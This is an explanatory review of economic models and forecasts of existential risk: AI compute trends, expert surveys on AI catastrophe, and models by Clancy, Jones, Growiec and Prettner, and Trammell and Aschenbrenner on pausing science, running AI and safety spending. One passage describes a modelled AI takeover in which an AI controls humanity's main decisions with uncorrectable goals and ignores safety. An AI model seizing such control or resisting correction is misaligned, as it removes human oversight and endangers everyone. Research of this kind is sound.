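Recent evidence on AI points mostly to methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and he attributed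 this to rapid progress in algorithms. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses that number of operations as its threshold for regulation.

Kaplan's examples show how much capability a model can gain after pretraining from reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trying tasks and receiving feedback. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Of two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

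Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects the pace to pick up even without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. But McCandlish also says, in the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家, that computing power remains an important basis for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which ideas work.

The AI company Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság (*Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, 2026). Only 27% of that went on serving paying users, and the remaining $6.5 billion paid for training, research and free users, among other things. AI-related borrowing in 2026 has passed $500 billion. A poor world could have written down the same algorithms, but could not have tested them at this scale.

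This makes the effect of a consumption cut hard to judge. If everybody consumed a tenth less and saved the difference, AI companies would sell fewer subscriptions, but investors would have more to lend. A good deal of lending now goes to data centres, so AI progress might speed up. If total output shrank instead, there would be less money for AI and everything else.

Even then the effect might be small. Each step up in capability multiplies the computing power needed, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses less capability than one might expect. If each step took ten times the computing power, for example, losing half the chips would set the laboratory back by less than a third of a step.

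If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year, destroying nine-tenths of the world's AI chips would delay that capability by about two years, or longer if the shortage also slowed research. Knowledge also spreads. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the Americans.

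A research halt looks more effective, because forecasters expect most of the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Their median estimates depended on how far AI advances by 2030.

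| AI-caused catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow case AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans. The forecast fivefold gap between the two cases by 2100 depends on technology, not on how much people consume. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the level of technology from the effect of its rate of change, because the rapid case has more of both. In their written reasons, the forecasters stressed the rate, arguing that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

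Some AI harm does depend on use. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The danger from infrastructure errors grows with the number of power grids and hospitals that rely on AI, much as emissions grow with driving. Aschenbrenner's formula fits this kind of harm fairly well, though a failure of that size would fall far short of extinction.

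### How much of the risk falls on each driver

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the risk from each hazard over the following hundred years. The table adds a driver for each hazard, in line with the answers above. The shares are fractions of the sum of these estimates, about 19%, which is slightly more than Ord's overall figure of one in six.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Share of the sum | Main driver |
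|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 53% | Technology, at great expense |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% | Technology |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 18% | Probably technology |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 11% | Unclear |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Stocks of weapons |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Consumption |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | Consumption |
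| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | under 0.1% | Mostly none |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | under 0.1% | None |

By this estimate, technology accounts for about 88% of the total and consumption for about 1%. The row for other man-made risks includes some, such as permanent totalitarian rule, that fit none of the drivers well. Even if that whole row were counted under consumption, consumption's share would be under 12%.

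These numbers are one philosopher's judgement from 2020, and the case for technology depends heavily on them. Somebody who thought AI and engineered pandemics were a hundred times less dangerous than Ord does would get a more even split. Newer surveys don't support such low estimates. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a December 2024 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, adds that about a tenth of the researchers invited had replied and that staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The 10% matches Ord's figure for AI, although the survey question set no deadline and covered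 some outcomes short of extinction.

In the 2026 expert panel, the median expert attributes 67% of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. The median forecasts in the rapid case were a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of one from any cause, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. In the slow case, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 30% share of the total risk also imply about 5% for other causes. Medians need not add up, so the match is only suggestive, but the experts seem to expect faster AI progress to add to the other dangers without changing them much.

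Some of the panel rejected the division itself, arguing that AI is becoming so entangled with other routes to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If AI helps somebody make a pathogen or leads somebody to misread a missile warning, the deaths could be counted under two hazards. This overlap moves risk between rows of Ord's table, but most of it still comes from technology.

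Assigning AI risk to a different driver would change the totals much more. If it is assigned to the wealth that funds AI rather than to knowledge, technology's share of Ord's total falls from 88% to 35%, and wealth and consumption together account for 54%. The growth models do not tie AI risk to wealth in this way, because in them scientists produce new ideas without equipment. But AI research needs chips, which a society buys out of its current output.

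Progress toward a dangerous AI system requires new spending on computing power every year, whereas a method for making a virus stays available once published. A society that came to value safety more could therefore slow this progress by buying less computing power. Cutting the budget would do less once somebody had trained such a system, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and anyone with a copy could keep running it.

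## Models of dangerous science and dangerous AI, 2023–2025

While the dispute over whether consumption or technology drives existential risk continued, several economists modelled engineered pathogens and AI, which account for most of the risk in Ord's estimates. They asked how much danger a society should accept in return for faster progress. Their answers depend partly on whether they attribute the danger to scientific knowledge, AI or consumption.

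### A year without science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, weighs the benefits of science against the danger of engineered viruses. Clancy supposes that from around 2038, science will have advanced enough for small groups or even individuals to make viruses far deadlier than natural ones. From then on, everybody faces an extra yearly chance of death, d. He calls this period the time of perils, though he means only the danger from biology.

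The danger in this model comes from the level of knowledge, so a pause in research can only delay it. If science stops for a year, the dangerous period starts a year later, and people far in the future have a year less progress in income and health.

Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who expects a child on the day the dangerous period begins, and who can pause science for a year. Without the pause, the child lives through one more dangerous year, with a chance d of dying in it. A child who dies will have no children, so the expected loss is 2 × d lifetimes. The pause costs the grandchild something, because discoveries take decades to reach ordinary people. By Clancy's estimate, the grandchild loses 0.125% of a lifetime's wellbeing through lower income and 0.261% through a shorter life. The losses on the two sides are equal when

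2 × d = 0.125% + 0.261%

which makes d about 0.2% a year. If the danger is greater than that, the parent should pause science.

The income figure is based on an estimate that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%. Utility in the model rises with the logarithm of income (γ = 1), and a year of healthy life today is worth 2 units, so a 0.25% rise in income adds 0.0025 units, or 0.125%. The health figure is based on world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and rising by about a third of a year annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of that rise.

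The full model covers the whole world population. It includes a 74-year gap between research and its effect on the average person, and a 2% chance each year that AI, a catastrophe or some other upheaval makes past trends useless as a guide. The break-even danger hardly changes, at 0.15% a year if population grows steadily and 0.13% if health gains diminish and population levels off. For comparison, covid-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's people in 2021.

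### What the forecasters expected

To judge whether the real danger will exceed the break-even, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 80 experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Participants debated their forecasts within their own group and then with the other, and could revise them at each stage. Prizes rewarded accurate answers to near-term questions and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

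The median superforecaster estimated a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The 14 biosecurity experts put the chance at about 10%. Clancy converted answers like these into yearly rates, after allowing for the chance that AI transforms the world first.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of dying in the dangerous period | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
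| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Good done by a dollar spent on science | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

The dollar figures are multiples of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and they leave out extinction. The value of the future is measured in years of the world's present welfare.

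Both groups put the danger to individuals well below the break-even level, so deaths from biological attacks do not by themselves justify a pause. Extinction matters more because it also destroys the future. By these figures, a year of science is worth about eight to eleven days of the present welfare of everyone alive. The experts put the chance of extinction at about one in 4,400 a year. If humanity has 95 years ahead, the expected loss from a year of that risk is also about eight days. Anyone who accepts that rate and expects humanity to have more than a century of good life ahead should prefer the pause.

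Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right. Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction. People who worried most about AI also gave higher odds to natural disasters, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an earlier project, specialists' middle estimates for biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one took place.

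Later evidence is less favourable to the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. This underestimate matters here because Clancy expects AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

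The conclusion depends on the extinction forecasts, which are also the weakest. The organisers feared spreading dangerous information, so they asked about extinction from engineered pathogens only in a survey separate from the main tournament. These forecasts are less credible than the others because they did not go through the tournament's rounds of debate.

### Whether faster science ends the danger sooner

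Clancy also gives a 50% chance that a pause would come too late, because researchers may already have published what a bioterrorist needs. He gives another 50% chance that faster science would reduce extinction risk by ending the danger sooner. Multiplying 25% by 50% by 50% leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

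Clancy declines to multiply the 6% chance that the experts' extinction rate applies by the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. The multiplication would imply that an extra year of science stops being worthwhile once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, unless faster science saves enough by ending the danger sooner. Clancy thinks that outcome is as likely as the bad one.

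The dangerous period in the model lasts about fifty years on average before some upheaval ends it, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to the time spent in danger. To offset this, an extra year of science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2%. Clancy estimates that it cuts ordinary mortality by 0.26%, about an eighth as much.

He is more hopeful about how scientists respond to a crisis. American funding for research on a disease roughly follows the number of deaths it causes, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 dealt with covid-19. The tournament forecasts also show a later decline in risk. If no upheaval comes first, the experts' answers imply a yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13%. The superforecasters' figures for the same periods are 0.04%, 0.06% and 0.05%.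 The rise and fall resembles a Kuznets curve, but the forecasts cover pandemics that kill at least 1% of people, most of which humanity would survive. The differences between forecasters were also much larger than these changes over time.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

A different technology is the source of danger in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. In the simpler of its two models, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year carries a chance δ of extinction. Then society switches the AI off, keeps the consumption it has reached and faces no further danger. As in Jones's Russian roulette model, the planner stops when the danger outweighs the growth, which happens when

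v(C) = g ÷ δ

Here v(C) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000.

If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the planner stops using it when v reaches 10. Let C be consumption, with today's level set at 1. With log utility (γ = 1), v equals 6 + ln C, which reaches 10 when consumption is e^4, or 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With γ = 2, v equals 7C − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's. That takes four and a half years, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

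If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should stop using the AI when v, the value of life, reaches 5. In the United States v is already higher than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Jones chose both risk figures as illustrations, to show how sharply the answer changes between them.

The assumption that danger ends when society stops using the AI is optimistic, because copies of the system would remain and a world that has stopped growing may face other dangers. The model also leaves out safety research. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until people have made AI safer, and to apply the rule only to the remaining risk.

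### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's other model, society risks extinction only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
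| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, utility has an upper bound, and Americans today are already fairly close to it, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth. Halving the death rate is worth far more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

The size of this effect depends on the discount rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate. At a death rate of 1%, the future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. At 0.5%, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A planner who valued only the longer lives would therefore accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything. The gain in consumption accounts for the rest of the accepted risk.

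If AI makes people richer without helping them live longer, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk. In the case with infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. At the lower discount rate, halving mortality makes the future about eleven times as valuable, partly because births continue at the same rate and the population grows faster forever. In a simpler example where the number of births each year is fixed, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

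The planner in these calculations treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, added the safety spending that the earlier paper left out. Here people will develop AI in any case, and the danger is a single chance of extinction at the end of a period, usually ten years. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

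s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending to reduce it rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 times annual consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, both meant as low values, the product of the three is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

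Jones's baseline case assumes a 1% existential risk, half of which can be removed by spending. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3% of GDP. When Jones drew the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, the best share averaged more than 8%. It was at least 1% in most cases, and near zero when the risk was low and spending was ineffective.

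These totals ignore future generations and are high because existing people value their own lives highly. Jones compares them with the covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. However, the effectiveness of safety spending, which plays the same role as β in Aschenbrenner's formula, is a guess.

### Consumption as the driver again

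In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner describe several ways humanity could die out after an AI takes over the world's main decisions. Most are sudden, but in one the danger builds up gradually. The AI starts with suitable goals that nobody can later correct, and it spends nothing on safety because it does not take into account that growth is making extinction more likely. The danger might come from war, a biological weapon, accumulating pollution, or people losing any purpose in an automated world. Growiec and Prettner assume that the danger grows with how advanced AI is and how much it produces, and they use consumption to represent both.

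With no safety goods, only consumption remains in Aschenbrenner's formula. At the 30% yearly growth that Growiec and Prettner think AI might bring, and with ε at 0.4, the hazard would double about every six years. A planner would reject almost any AI on those terms. They chose two milder formulas so that their warnings would not depend on such an explosive hazard:

δ = ε × log(C)

δ = δ_max × (1 − e^(−0.00005 × (C − 1)))

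In both formulas, C = 1 is the minimum consumption needed to live. Under the logarithmic formula, the hazard rises by the same amount each year when consumption grows at a constant rate. Under the capped formula, the hazard never exceeds δ_max. The table shows the most dangerous version of each that a planner would accept, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The planner's alternative is a world without an AI takeover, with 1.75% annual growth and no extinction risk.

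| γ | Largest ε, logarithmic formula | Largest δ_max, capped formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0048 | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 0.00087 | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | practically zero | 0.0088% a year |
| 2 | practically zero | 0.00004% a year |

At γ = 1, the planner accepts a logarithmic hazard that would end humanity after about 50 years on average. At γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner prefer, the planner rejects the logarithmic hazard altogether and accepts the capped one only if it stays below about 0.9% a century. If the danger is instead a one-time risk at the moment of takeover, the limit is 0.28%.

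These limits are so strict because the calculation starts with consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum, the value that fits the published results. At γ = 1.5, people at that level have reached 99.5% of the utility ceiling, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's estimate of 6. Starting from C = 16, which makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption at the same γ, the planner would accept a single gamble of about 16%, and a constant hazard of about 0.5% a year. The planner is still cautious when γ is above 1, but no longer rejects almost all risk.

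The starting point also makes the capped formula a weaker test of whether consumption drives risk. With C at 47,000, the hazard starts at 90% of its ceiling, and at 30% growth it reaches 99% in a little over two years. After that it is effectively constant, however much people consume.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate that, at γ = 1 and with the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up 87% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is far more than Jones's 15.8% of GDP, partly because the risk is ten times larger and partly because the payment eliminates the risk, while spending in Jones's model only reduces it.

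### Where a fall in risk comes from

The table shows what each model implies about the hazard over time.

| Model | Driver | Path of the hazard | Source of any fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy | Scientific knowledge | Jumps around 2038, then stays constant | An outside upheaval ends the period |
| Jones, yearly risk | Use of AI | Constant, then zero | Assumed to end with use |
| Jones, single gamble | Adoption of AI | Over at once | Assumed |
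| Jones, safety spending | Arrival of AI | Over after about ten years | Spending lowers it, then it ends by assumption |
| Growiec and Prettner, gradual danger | Consumption | Rises, or settles at a ceiling | None |

None of these models predicts an existential risk Kuznets curve. Growiec and Prettner expect one if the AI can correct its goals, but they take this from Aschenbrenner's result rather than deriving it from their own model. Clancy's evidence for a decline in risk comes from forecasters and the history of medical research. Jones's AI papers do not address any danger that outlasts the arrival of AI.

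A model can predict a fall in risk only if the danger lasts and a planner can keep spending to reduce it. Clancy's model includes a lasting period of danger, but in the main version nobody can make it safer. In Jones's model, the planner can spend on safety, but the risk occurs only once.

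## The 2024 revision: the level of technology as the driver

In a December 2024 paper, the successor to Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner combined a lasting danger with a planner who can keep spending to reduce it. The danger now comes from the level of technology. In a footnote, they note that Thorstad had criticised the earlier draft's model and say they believe the new one is "robust to this criticism". They give no reasons there, so the reply depends on how the new model works.

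The model is simpler than the old one, with no scientists and no separate stock of safety ideas. The level of technology, A, is a single number that grows regardless of what the planner does. An earlier version let the planner divide research between consumption and safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner report that faster growth seemed to affect risk in much the same way in that version.

### When the hazard depends on technology alone

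The paper first models an economy without a planner. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Each level brings its own dangers, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and its own protections, such as the ability to detect new diseases quickly. New inventions raise the hazard rate if they add more danger than protection.

Cumulative risk is normally a sum over years. But if technology always advances, the world passes through each level exactly once, so the sum can run over levels of technology instead. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, and that time is shorter when technology advances faster. In symbols,

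∫ δ dt = ∫ [δ(A) ÷ Ȧ] dA

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology is advancing as the world passes level A. Speed appears only as a divisor, so moving faster along the same path can't increase the total.

Suppose the world passes through three fifty-year stages with yearly hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05%, and is safe afterwards. Cumulative risk is 0.225, and the chance of survival is 80%. If technology advances twice as fast during the first stage only, the world reaches the most dangerous stage 25 years early, and the faster growth looks like a mistake to people living at the time. But cumulative risk falls to 0.2 and the chance of survival rises to 82%, because the world spends 25 fewer years at 0.1% and the same time as before in the later stages.

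If the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite, and a temporary acceleration leaves the chance of permanent survival at zero. A permanent acceleration can make that chance positive. Suppose the annual hazard is 0.1% ÷ A, where A is the level of technology and equals 1 today. If A grows by 0.01 every year, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to prevent an eventual catastrophe. If A instead grows by 1% a year, which is the same speed at first but faster later, the hazard falls by about 1% a year and humanity has about a 90% chance of never destroying itself.

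Permanent stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard never changes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation again. If each repetition of the century carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving ten repetitions and less than a 1% chance of surviving a hundred.

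The argument covers only a balanced acceleration, in which every technology arrives sooner by the same amount. Cheaper gene synthesis without better vaccines would put the world on a different and possibly more dangerous path. The argument also does not cover a boom that later reverses, which can raise cumulative risk in this model as it does in the 2019 model.

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, anyone who speeds it up for the sake of safety is relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. The paper tries to explain why it would reverse, starting by adding a planner to the model.

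### A planner who can give up consumption

In the next version, A is also the most that the world could consume. The planner chooses x, the fraction that people actually consume:

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^a × x^b

The rest of potential consumption, 1 − x, goes on safety. It includes spending on things like pandemic detection and the output that people lose when governments ban dangerous production processes. (The paper prints the exponents as α and β, which mean something else in the 2019 draft.)

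Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a = 1 and b = 2 in their simulation. With those values, doubling technology doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard by three-quarters. The formula closely resembles Stokey's for pollution, where z corresponds to x.

The 2024 revision places three conditions on the exponents. First, a is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if policy does not respond. This accepts Thorstad's starting point. Second, b is above 1, so safety spending has diminishing returns. The third and most important condition is that b is greater than a, so when technology improves, people can keep consuming the same amount, spend all the gains on safety, and end up safer than before. With the simulation's values, if technology doubles and people spend all the gains on safety, the hazard halves, because the A term doubles while halving x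 cuts the other term to a quarter.

### When safety becomes worth paying for

As in Stokey's model, the planner compares the gain from consuming 1% more, which is proportional to C^(1−γ), with the loss, b × δ × v. Consuming 1% more raises the hazard δ by b%, and a catastrophe would destroy the whole discounted future, which is worth v in utility.

A poor world again spends nothing on safety, and the hazard grows a times as fast as technology, or 2% a year in the simulation. The switch comes when

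A^(1−γ) = b × δ̄ × A^a × v

When γ is above 1, the left side falls as technology advances. The right side rises, both because the hazard is growing and because a richer future is worth more. The two sides therefore meet exactly once. After that, the planner keeps the gain and the loss equal, which gives

δ = C^(1−γ) ÷ (b × v)

This is Stokey's equation for pollution after the turning point, with v, the value of the future, in place of the harm done by a unit of pollution. That harm was fixed in Stokey's case, but v can grow, so the outcome depends on how fast v grows.

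If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and so does v. At γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 2%, v cannot exceed 100. The denominator then stops growing while the numerator keeps shrinking, so the hazard falls exponentially towards zero. If γ is exactly 1, the numerator is constant and v grows steadily, so the hazard falls like 1/t, which is too slow for permanent survival.

If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the gain from consumption, and the hazard settles at a constant. With γ at 0.5 and the simulation's other values, it settles at 0.5% a year, which gives humanity about 200 years on average. If technology had stopped at today's hazard of 0.1% a year, the average would have been 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth can therefore shorten the expected life of civilisation in this case.

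### The simulated path

The simulation uses γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 2% and technology growth of 2% a year. If its first year is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the present is year 75. At that point a year of life is worth four times annual consumption, and the hazard is about 0.1%. From then on, humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself.

The paper plots the planner's choice and the hazard. The numbers below come from solving its equations with the same values, and they give consumption as a multiple of today's.

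| Years from now | Potential consumption | Actual consumption | Share given up | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0% | 0.18% |
| 75 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 46% | 0.14% |
| 125 | 12 | 3.5 | 71% | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 7.6 | 92% | 0.07% |
| 325 | 665 | 17 | 97% | 0.04% |

In the long run the hazard falls at a rate of

[(b − a) × (γ − 1) ÷ (b + γ − 1)] × growth of technology

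which is 0.4% a year, so it halves about every 173 years. Consumption grows by 0.8% a year, because the planner spends the rest of the 2% growth on safety.

The 2019 simulation also started from a hazard of about 0.1% today, but gave only a 19.3% chance of permanent survival. Much of the improvement comes from the earlier peak in the hazard, which is 25 years away in the new simulation and several centuries away in the old one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the exponents and the scale of the hazard to put the peak at about that date and make the illustration clear, so the early peak is not a finding. If the hazard kept rising by 2% a year for 25 years after that date and then fell in the same way, the chance of survival would be roughly 48%.

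On this path, the hazard rises only while the planner spends nothing on safety, and starts to fall as soon as spending begins. This fits history badly, because the danger has arguably grown over the past century while safety spending rose from almost nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a variant in which the first small sacrifices of consumption are extremely effective. The planner then starts making them while the hazard is still rising, so the hazard curve has a smooth peak. The long-run rates stay the same.

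### A ten-year leap

Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine the effect of faster growth by supposing that technology instantly advances by ten years. The world then avoids the risk it would have faced during those years, which lowers cumulative risk by 0.011 and raises the chance of permanent survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

The day after the jump, technology is 22% more advanced and nobody has started spending on safety, so the hazard is 22% higher. Over the following twenty years the chance of catastrophe is 3.1%, compared with 2.6% without the jump. On the simulated path, the jump makes catastrophe more likely over any period shorter than about a century and less likely over longer ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides give this as a reason why people who care mostly about the near future might want to slow technology down, while those who care about the distant future should not.

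Once the planner is spending on safety, faster growth has a second benefit. The prospect of a richer future makes survival more valuable, so the planner accepts less risk at every level of technology, even before the extra growth arrives. But growth lowers the hazard only modestly. In the long run, doubling technology lowers it by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43%. With these exponents, doubling technology would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

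Permanent survival also requires fast enough growth. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the power must be greater than 5, given the simulation's values. A world with a constant population may or may not meet this condition. Under the 2019 draft's equation for new ideas, its productivity would grow in proportion to time in the illustrative case with k = 1, which is too slow, and as the sixth power of time with the values in that draft's simulation, which is fast enough.

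### The same formula with consumption in it

Since x is C ÷ A, the hazard formula has another form:

δ = δ̄ × A^(a−b) × C^b

With a = 1 and b = 2, the hazard is proportional to C² ÷ A. Doubling consumption quadruples the hazard if technology is held fixed, and doubling technology halves it if consumption is held fixed. This closely resembles Aschenbrenner's 2019 formula, with consumption as the source of danger and technology in place of safety goods.

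Trammell and Aschenbrenner present this version to explain why b has to be greater than a. Both forms are the same equation. Better technology raises the hazard if people always consume the same fraction of what they could, and lowers it if they always consume the same amount.

Technology in this model therefore does harm only when people use it to consume more. People could ban the use of a new technology and keep their old level of consumption at no extra risk, and one of the proofs relies on this. The appendix extends the main results to a much wider class of hazard formulas, but only to those in which the hazard vanishes as consumption approaches zero and the exponent on x (or its equivalent) is never smaller than the one on A.

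The appendix also includes an attempt to give the formula a better foundation. In this version, each unit of consumption carries a small risk of causing a catastrophe, and safety goods act as independent safeguards on each unit. With the simulation's values for γ and growth, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year, faster than in the main model. But this version relies on the assumption Thorstad rejected, that the danger comes from consumption.

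Under the 2019 formula with technology in place of consumption, moving every worker into safety leaves the hazard at 41% of its present level. Under the 2024 formula, the planner achieves the same reduction by giving up 36% of consumption, and giving up 95% cuts the hazard by 99.75%. The planner can reduce the hazard this far because the 2024 formula includes no danger that comes from knowledge alone.

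Suppose the model also includes a hazard of 0.01% a year, a tenth of today's, that remains however much consumption people give up. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 24%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If this hazard also grew with technology, by only 0.5% a year, the chance of escaping it for 1,000 years would be about 5%. Faster technological progress would then bring catastrophe sooner.

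### How much depends on b being greater than a

Even if knowledge alone poses no danger, the forecast is sensitive to the gap between the exponents. The table keeps b at 2 and the other values as in the simulation. The last column shows the chance of permanent survival if the hazard were 0.1% today and the long-run decline started immediately.

| a | Long-run growth of consumption | Yearly fall in the hazard | Time for the hazard to halve | Chance of survival |
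|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 173 years | 78% |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 347 years | 61% |
| 1.9 | 0.08% | 0.04% | 1,730 years | 8% |
| 2 | none | none | never | zero |

In the bottom row, extra technology has no effect on the hazard as long as people consume no more than before. The planner lets consumption rise to about one and a half times today's level and then holds it there forever, while technology keeps improving. The hazard stays at about 0.2% a year.

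History gives a rough idea of a. If output per person rose fivefold over the past century and the hazard tenfold, while people gave up almost nothing for safety, a is about 1.4. If the hazard rose 25-fold instead, a is 2.

For b, the appendix uses an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That spending is 0.064% of the world's consumption over the period, so a 5% cut in risk implies that b is at least 87.

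The estimate of 87 for b is far above any plausible value of a, but it covers only the first and cheapest safety measures. The long-run path depends on what happens when people already give up nearly all their consumption, which the estimate doesn't measure. The estimate also conflicts with the simulation, where the planner spends nothing on safety today. With b at 87, the planner would give up about 3% of consumption now and cut the hazard by about 95%. So either the estimate is much too high or, as Shulman and Thornley argue, the world spends much less on safety than the planner would.

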